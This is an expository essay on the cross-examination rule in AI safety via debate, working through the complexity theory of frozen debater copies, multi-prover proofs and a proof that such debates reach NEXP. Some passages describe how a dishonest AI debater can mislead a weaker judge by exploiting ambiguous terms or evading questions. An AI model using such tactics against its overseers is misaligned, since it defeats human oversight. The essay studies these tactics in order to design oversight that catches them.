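# Cross-examining frozen copies of an AI debater: the fixed-oracle argument and the claim that it reaches NEXP

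## What it means to question a frozen copy of a debater

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two equally strong models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns arguing opposite sides in short statements, up to a limit, and a weaker judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and names a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and only experiments can settle whether that is true.

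In 2020 *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work they had done at OpenAI, added a rule called cross-examination. It lets a debater question a frozen copy of its opponent, which is the opponent as it was at some earlier point, with no knowledge of anything that has happened since. The examined debater, A, is the one whose copies answer. The challenger, B, asks the questions and then points to a flaw. Barnes and colleagues claimed that the rule greatly enlarges the set of problems a debate can settle, and this claim can be stated exactly in complexity theory.

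### What an ordinary debate can settle

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. To prove a theorem about the debate game, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They give the debaters unlimited computing power.

A judge of this sort who works alone can answer the problems in the class P. If one debater may hand over evidence, the judge can handle NP, the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that are quick to check. If B may then reply, the answer is yes if A has some statement *x* such that the judge accepts no matter what reply *y* B gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. With polynomially many turns, the game reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer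 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

Debates of this kind can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE translates into such an alternating formula, so a debate with perfect play on both sides can settle it. Conversely, as Barnes and colleagues note, a computer with about as much memory as the transcript takes up can work out who wins by playing through all possible debates one after another, backtracking as it goes. Any problem such a debate settles is therefore in PSPACE.

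Counting primes shows how a debate can settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to some number *n* bits long. There are about 2ⁿ candidates, far too many for the judge to test. A states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and B says which. A splits that half in the same way, B chooses again, and after roughly *n* rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that number for primality.

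This works because every claim along the way is short and means one thing. A count of primes takes at most about *n* bits to write down. The same halving trick settles what a physical simulation will look like after exponentially many steps, provided that the full state of the simulation is small enough to write into the transcript. When the state is larger than anything the judge could read, the debaters can only describe it, and descriptions leave room for manoeuvre. (Irving and colleagues offer all of this as an analogy, incidentally. They do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.)

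### How an ambiguous word helps the dishonest side

Barnes and colleagues give their own prime-counting debate, with numbers small enough to show the trick. Debater A claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). A supports the false total with two smaller claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two primes "between 5 and 10".

If B attacks the claim about the upper range, A can say that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If B instead attacks the addition because 5 appears in both halves, A can say that "between" excludes 5. Each reply is defensible on its own, but no single meaning of "between" makes the whole argument correct. A can exploit this because the debate follows only one line of attack, and A hears that attack before having to choose a meaning.

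In a case this small, B could resolve the ambiguity by asking which meaning A intends. That isn't enough when a concept takes more words to define than the debate allows. The team's rules limited a debater's argument in each round to 250 characters and gave the judge at most ten minutes for the whole debate. The judge also can't rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because at that length the honest debater will be ambiguous too. The team ran into this repeatedly when people debated physics problems.

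The formal counterpart explains why ambiguity is related to PSPACE. Suppose we have the exponentially long computation again, but its states are too big to write down, so A gives vague descriptions of the state at the start, middle and end of some stretch. Exponentially many readings of the middle description may fit the first half, and exponentially many others may fit the second half, even though no reading fits both. B knows that A is wrong but cannot find out which half to attack by asking polynomially many ordinary questions.

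### The frozen-copy rule

Under the rule Barnes and colleagues wrote to deal with this, a debater may, instead of making an argument, pick any earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and ask a question about it in at most 200 characters. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, taken immediately after they wrote it, answers within the same limit. The question and answer then go into the transcript in place of the asker's argument, with a note of whose copy answered. The asker may put the question a moderate number of times, for instance ten, and choose which of the answers to show the judge.

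A debater may also ask about earlier answers, so B can question one copy about what another copy said. This questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up none of the judge's time until B quotes from it.

In the prime-counting example, B uses the rule before objecting to anything. It asks a copy of A to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. On that reading the two ranges fit together, so the addition is sound, but the upper range contains only one prime, 7. B therefore attacks the claim that it contains two. If the copy had included 5, B would have attacked the addition instead. If A later tries to switch meanings, B can show the judge the copy's answer. The rule reverses the order of moves, so that the copy has to commit to a meaning before it knows which claim B will attack.

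Barnes and colleagues argue that if the copy answers evasively, A should be unable to rely on the evasive claim afterwards, because B can quote the evasion. But they call their general argument for the rule "hand-wavy" and allow that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it.

The ten tries help B when a copy has no settled answer, since both meanings will probably turn up. They also create a risk for an honest debater who is occasionally inconsistent. If a copy gives a stray answer one time in twenty and the tries are independent, ten tries will produce at least one stray answer about 40% of the time, and B can show the judge that one.

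Human debaters can't be frozen, so the team had to invent substitutes for freezing them. Freezing a language model is easy. Its reply depends on its trained weights, the text in front of it and (usually) a random draw, so deleting the later text returns it to the earlier point. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes two ways to do this. One is to run several copies of the same model, and the other is to query one model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. The second way removes more than Barnes and colleagues do, since their copy retains everything up to the moment of freezing.

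### From a copy to a table of answers

An ideal frozen copy resembles what complexity theorists call an oracle. An algorithm can send an oracle a question and receive the answer in a single step, without seeing how it was produced. In the basic definition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, an oracle is a function from strings of a fixed length to 0 or 1, so the same question always gets the same answer. They also consider stochastic oracles, which sample a new answer each time, so the same question can get different answers.

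(Oracles have another use in this field, as a model of human judgement, which debaters and judge can consult but which nobody can write out as a program. A proof *relativises* if it stays valid when every party has the same black box to consult. Some celebrated theorems about proofs by questioning are false in that setting, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out.)

An oracle is like a table that lists an answer to every possible question. If a copy takes questions of 200 characters, written with only 26 letters and a space, its table has about 10²⁸⁶ rows. A never writes the table down, and B looks at only a handful of rows. But if the whole table is fixed before the first question arrives, the copy is a *committed oracle*, and A has in effect submitted a document of exponential length that B can open at any line.

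NEXP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. It contains all of PSPACE. Complexity theorists expect NEXP to be much larger than PSPACE, although nobody has proved that the two differ.

The NEXP problem that matters most for debate is Succinct 3-SAT, and a formula with three variables is enough to show what it involves. Let *x*, *y* and *z* each be true or false, and write down eight clauses, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. Each clause joins the three variables with "or". A 0 in the clause's number leaves the corresponding variable as it is, and a 1 puts "not" in front of it:

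- Clause 000: *x* or *y* or *z*
- Clause 101: (not *x*) or *y* or (not *z*)
- Clause 111: (not *x*) or (not *y*) or (not *z*)

and so on for the other five. The 3-SAT question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true at once. For this formula the answer is no. Setting *x* true, *y* false and *z* true breaks clause 101, and in the same way each of the eight possible choices breaks exactly the clause that carries its number.

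Suppose A claims there is a solution anyway. If A hears which clause B is attacking before giving any values, A can always satisfy that clause, because each clause is easy to satisfy on its own, as in the "between 5 and 10" example. If A is a committed oracle, B learns the values of *x*, *y* and *z* first and can use them to find the broken clause.

"Succinct" refers to the one-line recipe that produced all eight clauses. In Succinct 3-SAT, the recipe is a small circuit that takes a clause's number and returns its three variables, each with or without a "not". A small circuit can describe a formula with more clauses than anyone could list, and a solution to that formula may be exponentially long. Succinct 3-SAT is NEXP-complete, so every problem in NEXP can be translated into it quickly, and a debate that can settle it can settle the entire class. The claim that frozen copies take debate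 from PSPACE to NEXP depends on using A's answer table to hold a solution to such a formula.

### Other procedures under the same name

Researchers also use "cross-examination" for a game that involves no frozen copies. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out a computation in full, gate by gate, and a second debater points to a single gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's location and three more bits, which are its stated value and its two inputs. That is log₂ *m* + 3 bits for a circuit of *m* gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This saves the judge a lot of time, but it does not take debate beyond PSPACE, or strictly PSPACE/poly, which adds some fixed advice for each input length. Everything the second debater can challenge is already written down, so there is no hidden table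 to consult.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate mixes the two meanings of cross-examination. Its definition lets the debaters and the judge query independent copies that cannot communicate, and also lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. In its simplest protocol, A writes out the whole computation and B points to one mistake. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adopts another protocol from the 2023 paper, in which B may halt the debate at a step it disputes and each debater also asks a copy of the other for a random number. The two numbers together make a coin toss. The copies supply this randomness, and B does not search their answers for contradictions.

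Cross-examination can also have its everyday meaning of asking follow-up questions of an opponent who remembers the whole conversation. Such questions were easy to evade in the early, free-form debates run by Barnes and colleagues, where a dishonest debater who disliked a question pretended not to understand it and asked a different one back. A model that remembers the conversation can fit each answer to everything said so far, and freezing the copy is meant to prevent this.

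The NEXP claim applies only to frozen copies, and it holds if the copy behaves as the proof assumes. A real language model usually generates text with some randomness, and the wording around a question can change the model's answer. Applying the claim to a language model therefore requires knowing which conditions the proof places on the copy and whether a copy of the model meets them.

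## The theorem that separated provers amount to a fixed oracle

Cryptographers got to this idea first, while looking for a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more about it. The known methods relied on the unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) removed that assumption in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* by using two provers and keeping them apart.

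A prover is a party with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a *verifier* of some claim, for instance that a formula has a solution. The verifier is the judge of the previous section, except that it can also toss coins. The provers may lie, agree on a strategy beforehand, and share a tape of random digits. But once the questioning begins, they can't send each other messages, and neither sees what the verifier asks the other. Ben-Or and colleagues require that honest provers get a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, and that no provers, whatever their strategy, get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3.

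They compare the provers to two suspects who have carefully prepared a joint alibi and are then questioned in separate rooms. If the suspects have left some details open, one of them eventually has to improvise, and the other can't hear what he made up. If they have rehearsed an answer to every possible question, they have in effect written out a table that each of them reads from, which is already close to the theorem.

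### Why a fixed answerer is easier to catch

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, made the table explicit. (The paper dates from 1988, and the journal version from 1994.) They replaced the provers with a single committed oracle, whose table is complete before the first question. Write M for the verifier, *x* for the input and *n* for the length of *x*. M recognises a set L of inputs if two conditions hold:

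- If *x* is in L, there is an oracle with which M accepts *x* with probability greater than 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.
- If *x* is not in L, then M accepts *x* with probability less than 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the oracle.

The first condition requires only that one good table exist, while the second covers every table a liar could write. For a 50-bit input, the second condition limits the liar's chance of success to less than one in a thousand trillion.

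A liar who must write down every answer in advance can be caught in a lie that an adaptive liar could sustain. Suppose the liar claims that three true-or-false variables all have different values, which is impossible because there are only two values. The verifier picks one of the three pairs at random and asks for its two values, one after the other. A liar who can adapt answers "true" and then "false", and passes every time. If the answers are fixed in a table, at least one pair has equal entries, so the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/3.

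With three variables, the verifier could ask for all of them, and then the adaptive answerer would fail too. With exponentially many variables, the verifier can ask for only a few of the values. An adaptive answerer only has to keep those few consistent with each other, while a table has to be consistent everywhere the verifier might have looked.

### From separated provers to one table

Fortnow and colleagues proved that a verifier can recognise exactly the same sets by questioning separated provers as by consulting a committed oracle.

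A verifier V questions several provers. We can assume that each prover's message is a single bit, since V can ask for a longer message one bit at a time. The oracle machine M imitates V and records every message. Whenever V would send a prover a message, M instead asks the oracle a question containing the input *x*, the prover's number, the round number and everything V has sent that prover so far. So if V has sent prover 2 the messages *p*, *q* and *r*, the prover's third answer is in the row of the oracle's table labelled (*x*, 2, 3, *p*, *q*, *r*). If the third message had been *s*, M would have looked in a different row. Because each question includes everything the prover has been sent, the table can stay fixed even though the prover could adapt its answers to the earlier questions it received.

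The label leaves out what V sent to the other provers. If the provers could talk during the questioning, prover 2's answer might depend on what V had asked prover 1, so one row could need to hold two different answers.

If the claim is true, a table filled with the honest provers' answers makes M accept as often as V would. Suppose instead that the claim is false but some table still makes M accept too often. Each prover could then answer from its own copy of that table, and V would accept just as often, which contradicts the assumption that V's protocol works. The provers' shared tape of random digits makes no difference. A strategy that uses the tape succeeds with some average probability, so at least one setting of the tape does at least as well as the average, and the provers could have fixed that setting in advance.

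Ben-Or and colleagues mention this "memoryless" version in a remark and add a warning. It is just as good for establishing what is true, but it doesn't protect the provers' secrets, because an answerer without memory can't check that the history in the question is the real one. A devious verifier could make the history up. (A frozen copy of a debater is in the same position. It has only the transcript that someone puts in front of it.)

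### From one table to many separated provers

The other direction is harder to prove because nothing forces separated provers to answer from the same table. The verifier has to ask its questions in a way that leaves the provers almost nothing to gain by answering from different tables.

Suppose that M runs for at most nᵏ steps on an input of length *n*, for some constant *k*, so it asks the oracle at most nᵏ questions. The new verifier V puts 4nᵏ⁺¹ provers in a random order and simulates M. Each time M would ask the oracle a question, V asks the next *n* provers instead. If all *n* give the same answer, V uses it; otherwise, V rejects immediately. Each prover gets at most one question, so it cannot adapt its answer to earlier questions. V questions at most nᵏ⁺¹ provers, which leaves at least 3nᵏ⁺¹ who never get a question.

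Honest provers all answer from the good table, so they always agree and V accepts as often as M does. For dishonest provers, Fortnow and colleagues construct a table that lists, for every possible question, the answer most of the 4nᵏ⁺¹ provers would give (either answer if they split evenly). This table is also an oracle, so by the second condition M accepts a false claim with probability less than 2⁻ⁿ when consulting it. The provers can do better only if, on some question, all *n* provers that V asks give the minority answer.

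Take the first question on which this happens, and treat the groups that answered the earlier questions as given. More than 3nᵏ⁺¹ provers are still waiting. At most 2nᵏ⁺¹ of them, half the original number, would give the minority answer to this question. The chance that the next prover in line is one of them is therefore less than 2/3, and the chance that all *n* are is at most (2/3)ⁿ. M asks at most nᵏ questions, so the chance of this happening on any of them is at most nᵏ(2/3)ⁿ. Adding the two ways of fooling V gives

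2⁻ⁿ + nᵏ(2/3)ⁿ < (nᵏ + 1)(2/3)ⁿ.

Let *n* be 50 and *k* be 2. V then has 500,000 provers, puts each of up to 2,500 questions to a group of 50, and leaves at least 375,000 provers unused. The bound on the error probability is 2,501 × (2/3)⁵⁰, or about 4 in a million. For *n* = 10, the same formula gives about 1.75, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, so the argument needs sufficiently long inputs. V can reduce the error further by repeating the whole procedure, one run after another.

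The idle provers keep the odds steady. If V used up nearly everyone, it might use up the majority first and leave mostly dissenters for the last few groups. Fortnow's doctoral thesis, *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), has an earlier version of the proof that uses nᵏ⁺¹ provers and keeps none idle. It bounds each group's chance separately, without conditioning on the earlier groups, and arrives at (nᵏ + 1)2⁻ⁿ.

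### Doing it with two provers

*Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1990) gave a version that needs only two provers instead of half a million. The verifier asks the first prover all of M's oracle questions, then picks one at random, puts it to the second prover, and rejects if the two answers differ.

The second prover receives a single question and doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answers form a table with one entry for each possible question. The first prover receives all the questions and can adapt its answers to them. But adapting helps only when an answer differs from the second prover's table, and the verifier may happen to check that answer.

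Suppose M asks ten questions, and a lying pair can pass a round only if at least one of the first prover's answers differs from the table. The verifier detects the difference with probability at least 1/10, so the pair passes one round with probability at most 0.9, and 50 rounds with probability at most 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. (This leaves out the tiny chance that the table itself fools M.) At 11 questions per round, 50 rounds take 550 questions. If M asks 1,000 questions, reaching the same 0.5% takes about 5,300 rounds and more than five million questions, because both the number of rounds and the length of each round grow with the number of questions M asks.

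The rounds have to run one after another, but they don't have to be independent. Babai and colleagues stress that the provers may change their answers in light of earlier rounds, and may even talk to each other between rounds. Whatever happened before, the chance of escaping detection in the next round is still at most 0.9. So the second prover's table only has to stay fixed within each round.

Ben-Or and colleagues had already used a similar check to replace any number of provers with two. Their verifier sends the first prover all its coin tosses and gets back the entire conversation it would have had with *k* separate provers. It then picks one of those *k* at random, asks the second prover the questions meant for that prover, and compares the answers. A forged conversation passes with probability at most 1 − 1/*k*.

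All these checks test for consistency. Two suspects who read from the same false alibi will never contradict each other, so M must use its own questions to expose the flaws in the alibi.

### How much a fixed table can prove

Fortnow and colleagues also showed that no problem outside NEXP can have a proof of this kind. If M runs for nᵏ steps, it can't write down a question longer than nᵏ bits, so the table has 2^(nᵏ + 1) − 1 rows. NEXP is the class of problems that an exponential-time machine can solve if it is allowed to guess. Such a machine can guess the whole table, run M on every possible sequence of coin tosses and count how often M accepts. M accepts on nearly every sequence if the claim is true and the table is good, but on hardly any if the claim is false, whatever the table, so the machine answers yes if M accepts on more than half of the sequences.

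The backtracking search that keeps ordinary debate within PSPACE fails here. In an ordinary debate, everyone sees everything said so far, so a debater can choose the best reply separately at every point. A table entry must give the same answer wherever the verifier might ask that question, so the machine can't choose it in one branch of the search and discard it in the next.

In 1988, nobody knew whether separated provers could come close to NEXP. Ben-Or and colleagues left open whether two provers could prove more than one prover could, and Fortnow found that the known methods couldn't settle whether separated provers can handle even coNP, the problems whose *no*-answers have short proofs. Babai and colleagues then showed that separated provers reach all of NEXP. Others had just shown that a single prover who can adapt reaches exactly PSPACE, and Babai and colleagues attribute the apparent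 jump in power to an oracle being unable to adapt.

To reach NEXP, Babai and colleagues have the table hold a claimed solution to an exponentially long formula, in a redundant encoding where one wrong value changes almost every entry. The encoding is needed because a false solution may break only one clause out of 2¹⁰⁰. If the table held the solution unencoded and the verifier checked a random clause, the verifier would almost certainly miss the broken one.

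The first step is to turn logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Clause 101 from the formula in the previous section, "(not *x*) or *y* or (not *z*)", fails only when *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and *z* = 1. The product *x*(1 − *y*)*z* equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven, so it penalizes breaking the clause. A solution makes the sum of all the penalties 0. For the eight clauses of that formula the sum is always exactly 1, which again shows that the formula has no solution. In the full construction, Babai and colleagues square the penalties so that they can't cancel, and add a term that forces the table's original entries to be 0 or 1.

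The verifier now has to check that a sum with exponentially many terms is 0, and it does this one variable at a time with a prover's help. The prover states the sum as a polynomial in the first variable, with all the other variables already summed over. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, replaces the first variable with a random number, and asks for the polynomial in the second variable. If the claimed total is wrong, the prover has to state a wrong polynomial to pass this check. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places, so the wrong polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random number, and the prover has to lie again about a smaller sum. With 100 variables, degree 10 and random numbers drawn from a million values, a false total goes undetected with probability at most 0.1%. This is much like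 the prime-counting debate, except that a random number replaces B's choice of which half to attack.

At the end, the verifier must compute one penalty itself, which requires three values from the table at random points where the variables are no longer 0 or 1. The original table has no rows for such points, so the prover's side must supply an extended table. Any table of values at 0s and 1s has exactly one *multilinear* extension, meaning one that changes linearly when one variable changes and the others stay fixed.

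This extension spreads an error. If a table with two variables has four entries that are all 0, its extension is 0 everywhere. Changing the entry at (1, 1) to 1 makes the extension *xy*. When *x* and *y* each range from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 points, and *xy* is nonzero at 9,801 of them. Changing one of the table's four entries therefore changes the extension at 98% of these points.

A liar could still submit a table that isn't multilinear. The verifier therefore picks random lines along which only one variable changes, asks for the values at random points on each, and rejects if the values on any line don't change linearly. In the hardest part of the paper, Babai and colleagues prove that a table with a good chance of passing agrees with a multilinear one nearly everywhere. The few bad entries seldom matter, because the three values needed at the end also come from random points. Finally,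 the two-prover check turns the procedure into an interrogation of two provers.

The proof needs the formula itself in order to rewrite it as arithmetic, so it does not relativise. It needs all this machinery because the verifier uses only coin tosses to choose its checks. Babai and colleagues credit Simon and Orponen with an earlier game in which a powerful opponent questions the oracle instead, and that game also captures exactly NEXP.

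### An error about asking everything at once

The 1988 version of the paper by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser contained a mistake that matters to anyone who questions copies in batches. They claimed that two provers can replace a single adaptive prover in one round of questions, and that three provers can replace any number in two rounds. Ben-Or and colleagues repeated the claim the same year. To make errors rarer without adding rounds, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser assumed that the verifier could play many games at the same time and treat them as independent. They published *Errata for On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* in 1990, and the journal version gives a counterexample from Fortnow's thesis.

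The verifier sends the first prover a random bit *a* and the second a random bit *b*. They reply with bits *c* and *d*. The verifier computes "*a* or *c*" and "*b* or *d*", each of which is 1 if either of its bits is 1, and accepts if the two results differ. A prover's reply affects the outcome only if that prover received a 0. The provers can win at most half the time.

Now the verifier plays two of these games at once, so each prover sees two bits before replying. If the games were independent, the provers would win both with probability at most 1/4. But suppose each prover replies 00 if both its bits are 0, and 11 otherwise. Each prover's two results are then 00 with probability 1/4 and 11 with probability 3/4. The provers win both games whenever exactly one of them has 00, which happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. This strategy lowers their chance of winning each game from 1/2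 to 3/8, but because they always win both or lose both, their chance of winning both is also 3/8, which is more than 1/4.

A series of papers by Cai, Condon, Feige, Lapidot, Lipton, Lovász and Shamir soon recovered more than the original claim by showing that every problem in NEXP has a proof with two provers, a single round and an exponentially small chance of error. The papers relied on special features of the protocol of Babai and colleagues, and left open whether, for games in general, the chance of winning every game played in parallel falls exponentially with the number of games. Raz showed in 1998 that it does for two provers, as *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (2025) recounts.

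For three or more provers, the question is still open. Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, prove that the chance falls exponentially in games where the verifier only checks the sum of the answers. They report that the best known result for games in general is that the chance tends to zero. *Parallel Repetition for 3-Player XOR Games* (2024) gives the best general rate for three players as "inverse Ackermann", which is so slow that the chance would barely fall over any number of games anyone could actually play.

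Neither direction of the equivalence theorem depends on any of this, because its repetitions run one after another. For frozen copies, the remedy is to give each copy only one question. A copy that receives twenty questions together can make its answer to the first depend on the other nineteen, so no single row holds that answer.

### Copies of one model

A frozen copy of a language model is an oracle by definition if it runs without randomness and sees only the transcript up to the freezing point and one question, because the same text then always produces the same answer. Querying a thousand such copies is the same as querying one table of answers a thousand times. The challenger gains nothing by checking one copy against another, since they would always agree, even on false answers.

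The theorem allows the copies to share weights, because the 1988 provers could agree on everything before the questioning began. The proofs only require that the provers can't communicate during the questioning.

The consistency test is worth running only if the copies can differ, because of randomness or the text around the question, or if they can adapt. A copy can adapt if it remembers earlier questions or can see what the challenger has asked the others.

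## The proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP

The proof by Babai and colleagues needs its elaborate encoding because checking clauses at random would almost never find a single violated one. In a debate, if B knows A's answer table, B can point the judge to the violated clause, and the proof becomes short enough to check by hand.

Barnes and colleagues claim the result in their post but leave the proof to a linked document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*. One reader found that document hard to follow and asked for a version in standard terms. Such a version can be written using succinct 3-SAT.

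### The game

The input is the small circuit that describes the formula, and it takes clause numbers *m* bits long. A claims that the formula has a solution, and B claims that it has none. They play as follows:

1. A states its claim, and the judge freezes A at that point.
2. B sends the judge the number of one clause.
3. The judge runs the circuit on that number to find the clause's three variables.
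4. The judge asks three separate frozen copies of A for one value each. A copy sees the circuit, A's claim and the name of its own variable, and nothing else.
5. The judge puts the values into the clause. A wins if the clause is true, and B wins if it is false.

Suppose A is a committed oracle. Its table gives every variable a value, so the table is a candidate solution. If the formula has a solution, A can use it as the table, and every clause B could name is true. If the formula has no solution, every table breaks at least one clause. B names a broken clause, the copies return the values that break it, and B wins. With best play on both sides, A therefore wins exactly when the formula has a solution. No step depends on chance, so there is no error probability to bound.

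The judge runs one small circuit and asks three questions, which takes polynomial time. If clause numbers are 100 bits long, B sends 100 bits and the judge reads three entries from a table that may have more than 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Every problem in NEXP can be translated into Succinct 3-SAT, so this game can decide every problem in NEXP.

The impossible claim from the previous section, that three true-or-false variables all have different values, makes a good test. As a formula, it needs two clauses for each pair of variables, one to rule out "both false" and one to rule out "both true":

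- Clause 000: *x* or *y*
- Clause 001: (not *x*) or (not *y*)
- Clause 010: *y* or *z*
- Clause 011: (not *y*) or (not *z*)
- Clause 100: *x* or *z*
- Clause 101: (not *x*) or (not *z*)

(To fill the third place, each clause repeats its last entry. The spare numbers 110 and 111 repeat the first two clauses.)

Suppose A's table has *x* true, *y* false and *z* true. B sends 101. The judge runs the circuit, gets "not *x*, not *z*, not *z*", and asks one copy for *x* and two others for *z*. All three answer "true", so the clause is false and B wins. A would have lost with any other table too, because each variable is either true or false, so at least two of the three must match, and one of the clauses for that pair forbids it. B catches this lie every time, whereas a verifier who picked a pair at random could be sure of catching it only one time in three.

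The judge has to ask a separate copy about each variable in a clause. A single copy asked about both could answer "true" and then "false", like the adaptive liar in the previous section, and all six clauses would come out true. The copies also must not see the number of the clause B has chosen, so the judge freezes A before B speaks.

B also has to know A's table. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer a question. The rules let B question copies of A before choosing a clause, but if B had to find one broken clause among 2¹⁰⁰ this way, it would do hardly better than a verifier that picks clauses at random.

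This game can't settle any problem outside NEXP as long as the judge questions only copies of A. As with separated provers, an exponential-time machine can guess the whole table and then check it. This still works if A and B keep arguing in the ordinary way after the freeze. Once the table is fixed, they exchange only a polynomial number of short messages, so the debate can go in at most exponentially many ways. The machine has time to try them all, and it answers yes if A can force a win. So this version of the game, with only the debater who says "yes" frozen, settles exactly the problems in NEXP.

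### The version with an exponentially long computation

Barnes and colleagues explain their claim with a different problem, the exponentially long computation whose states A can describe only vaguely. A makes a false claim about the final state and describes the state halfway through.

In the first round, B needs only one question. Exactly one middle state follows from the start and, by assumption, exactly one leads to the final state A has claimed. These two states differ in at least one bit, so B asks for a bit where they differ. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. (The post swaps the two halves, apparently by mistake.) A round later, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch may also be vague, and one question is no longer enough to locate the error.

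Frozen copies avoid this problem. Suppose that for every moment *k* and every bit *i* of the state, a copy frozen at the start of the debate gives one answer more than half the time. Together, these majority answers define a complete state Sₖ for every moment. Since A's final state is false, the sequence must contain a wrong step, and B knows where it is. B keeps attacking whichever half contains the wrong step until a single step remains, from Sⱼ to Sⱼ₊₁. That step involves only a few bits, and the judge can read them all.

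A now has to state those bits. If A's answers match Sⱼ and Sⱼ₊₁, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If A changes a bit, B asks copies of A frozen at the start about that bit until one gives an answer that contradicts A, then shows that answer to the judge.

The post calls this "Case 1" and doesn't work out any others. Because a bit has only two values, the only other cases are exact ties and copies that give no usable answer. Barnes and colleagues offer only their informal argument for evasive copies.

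As written, the sketch also shows only that cross-examination reaches EXP, the class of problems a machine can solve in exponentially many steps without guessing. NEXP contains EXP, and nobody knows whether the two are equal. To reach NEXP, A can place an exponentially long proof next to the input in the machine's first state for the machine to check. A's table then has to fix the proof as well as every step of the check.

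The halving is unnecessary too, since a B that knows the table can go straight to the error. The computation forms a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. Each square records what the cell contains, whether the machine is currently reading it and, if so, what the machine is about to do. Because the machine reads and changes one cell at a time, a square depends only on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. B names a square, and the judge asks four copies for one square each, then checks whether the named square follows from the three above it. B can instead point to a square in the first row that misstates the input, or to a final result other than "accept". With 2⁵⁰ moments and 2⁵⁰ cells, naming a square takes 100 bits. Rewriting these local rules as clauses is the usual way to prove that Succinct 3-SAT is NEXP-complete, so this game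 is essentially the same as the Succinct 3-SAT game.

### Older games of the same kind

Complexity theorists studied this kind of game before it was applied to AI systems. Babai and colleagues credit Simon and Orponen with a game between an "existential oracle" and a "universal player". The names come from the winning condition: *there is* a table such that, *for every* challenge, the judge accepts. A's frozen copies are the oracle, and B is the universal player.

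They also mention a game by Peterson and Reif in which two players who can't communicate face a single opponent who talks to both. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, describe a one-round version. The opponent, Black, picks two sets of values, X₁ and X₂. White 1 sees only X₁ and replies with Y₁, while White 2 sees only X₂ and replies with Y₂. White's side wins if the four sets satisfy a formula that everyone knew beforehand. Deciding whether White's side can always win is NEXP-complete, even though each player moves only once. Demaine and Heroor point this out because other games generally need many alternating moves to be this hard.

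In the same set-up, two frozen copies are enough for Succinct 3-SAT. B asks White 1 for all three values in some clause and asks White 2 for the value of one of those variables. White's side wins if the three values make the clause true and the single value agrees with them. White 2's possible answers form a table of values for the variables, and if the formula has no solution, that table makes some clause false. If B asks White 1 about that clause, White 1 has to give values that make it true, so at least one of them differs from White 2's table, and B asks White 2 about that variable.

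Babai and colleagues point out that in both of these older games, a player who tosses coins can replace the universal player without making the class any smaller. Cross-examination uses an opponent again instead of the coin-tossing player.

The proof also has a version for problems in NP. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* describes a "proof-checker" defined by Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani. It runs for a number of steps proportional to log *n*, just enough to write down one clause's number and look up its variables and their values. It splits into a separate branch for every clause and accepts only if all the branches accept. Checkers of this kind handle exactly the problems in NP. If every length grows exponentially, log *n* becomes a polynomial and NP becomes NEXP, with one branch for each challenge that B could make.

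### Judges who are not formulas

Besides being long, the proof by Babai and colleagues does not relativise. This is a drawback for debate because the proof can fail when the parties have to consult a black box, such as a person's judgement.

Suppose the debate is about whether some very large plan exists in which a person would approve of every part. The clauses now depend on the person's answers. To use the encoding, the verifier would need to set variables to random numbers instead of 0 or 1. A person can consider a part of a plan with or without some feature, but has no opinion about a part in which the feature takes the value 437. If the person answered anyway, the answers would almost certainly not fit together as the values of a polynomial must.

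Debate researchers have taken from this the rule of thumb that a theorem about proof by questioning is useful for human judges only if it relativises. The rule doesn't apply when the judge is a program that everyone can read, and a theorem that relativises may still fail for other reasons. In particular, the rule accounts for the limits of human intuition but not for those of the debaters.

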